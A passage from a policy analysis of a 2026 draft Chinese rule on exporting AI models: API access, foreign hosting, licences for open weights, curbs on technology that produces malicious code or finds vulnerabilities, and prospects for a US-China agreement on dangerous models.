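The draft is almost the reverse of what American officials would want. It leaves API access unrestricted, although this sends customers' prompts to China, and places the strictest requirement on installing a model on a foreign company's servers, which keeps customers' data out of China. If Moonshot agreed to let Microsoft host a future model, it might need Beijing's permission to carry out the deal.

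The draft is mild on open weights. The ministry says it wants to encourage open source and would approve such exports almost as soon as a company files for them. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed their registrations for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that an account linked to state television said AI companies could continue selling their products "as usual".

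But developers would still need the automatic licence, and the government could later make it harder to get. The draft also prohibits the export of AI technology that generates and alters malicious code, and restricts technology that helps to find software vulnerabilities. A strong general coding model can do both to some degree. If officials classed such a model as prohibited technology, the automatic licence would presumably not help its developer.

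Webster, writing before the draft, expected Chinese officials to stop open releases only when risks they could not otherwise reduce outweighed the economic and diplomatic benefits. He doubted fear of dissidents would persuade them, because the state already monitors its internet closely. A cyberattack on Chinese systems or proof that a model could help make a dangerous pathogen seems more likely to persuade them. The leading Chinese open models are roughly six months behind the best American ones, so officials may also expect the Americans to encounter new dangers first, which would give China time to block a release.

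The October draft cites similar dangers. In September the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). An agreement on which models are too dangerous to publish would affect far more people than an American ban on use, though each government would have to trust the other's tests.

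A Chinese limit would leave Kimi K3 and every other published model in circulation, but it would constrain people an American ban cannot reach. If Beijing held back Kimi K4, a start-up in Boston, a bank in Seoul and a criminal gang would have to use K3 or another company's model, while the Chinese security services could still use K4.
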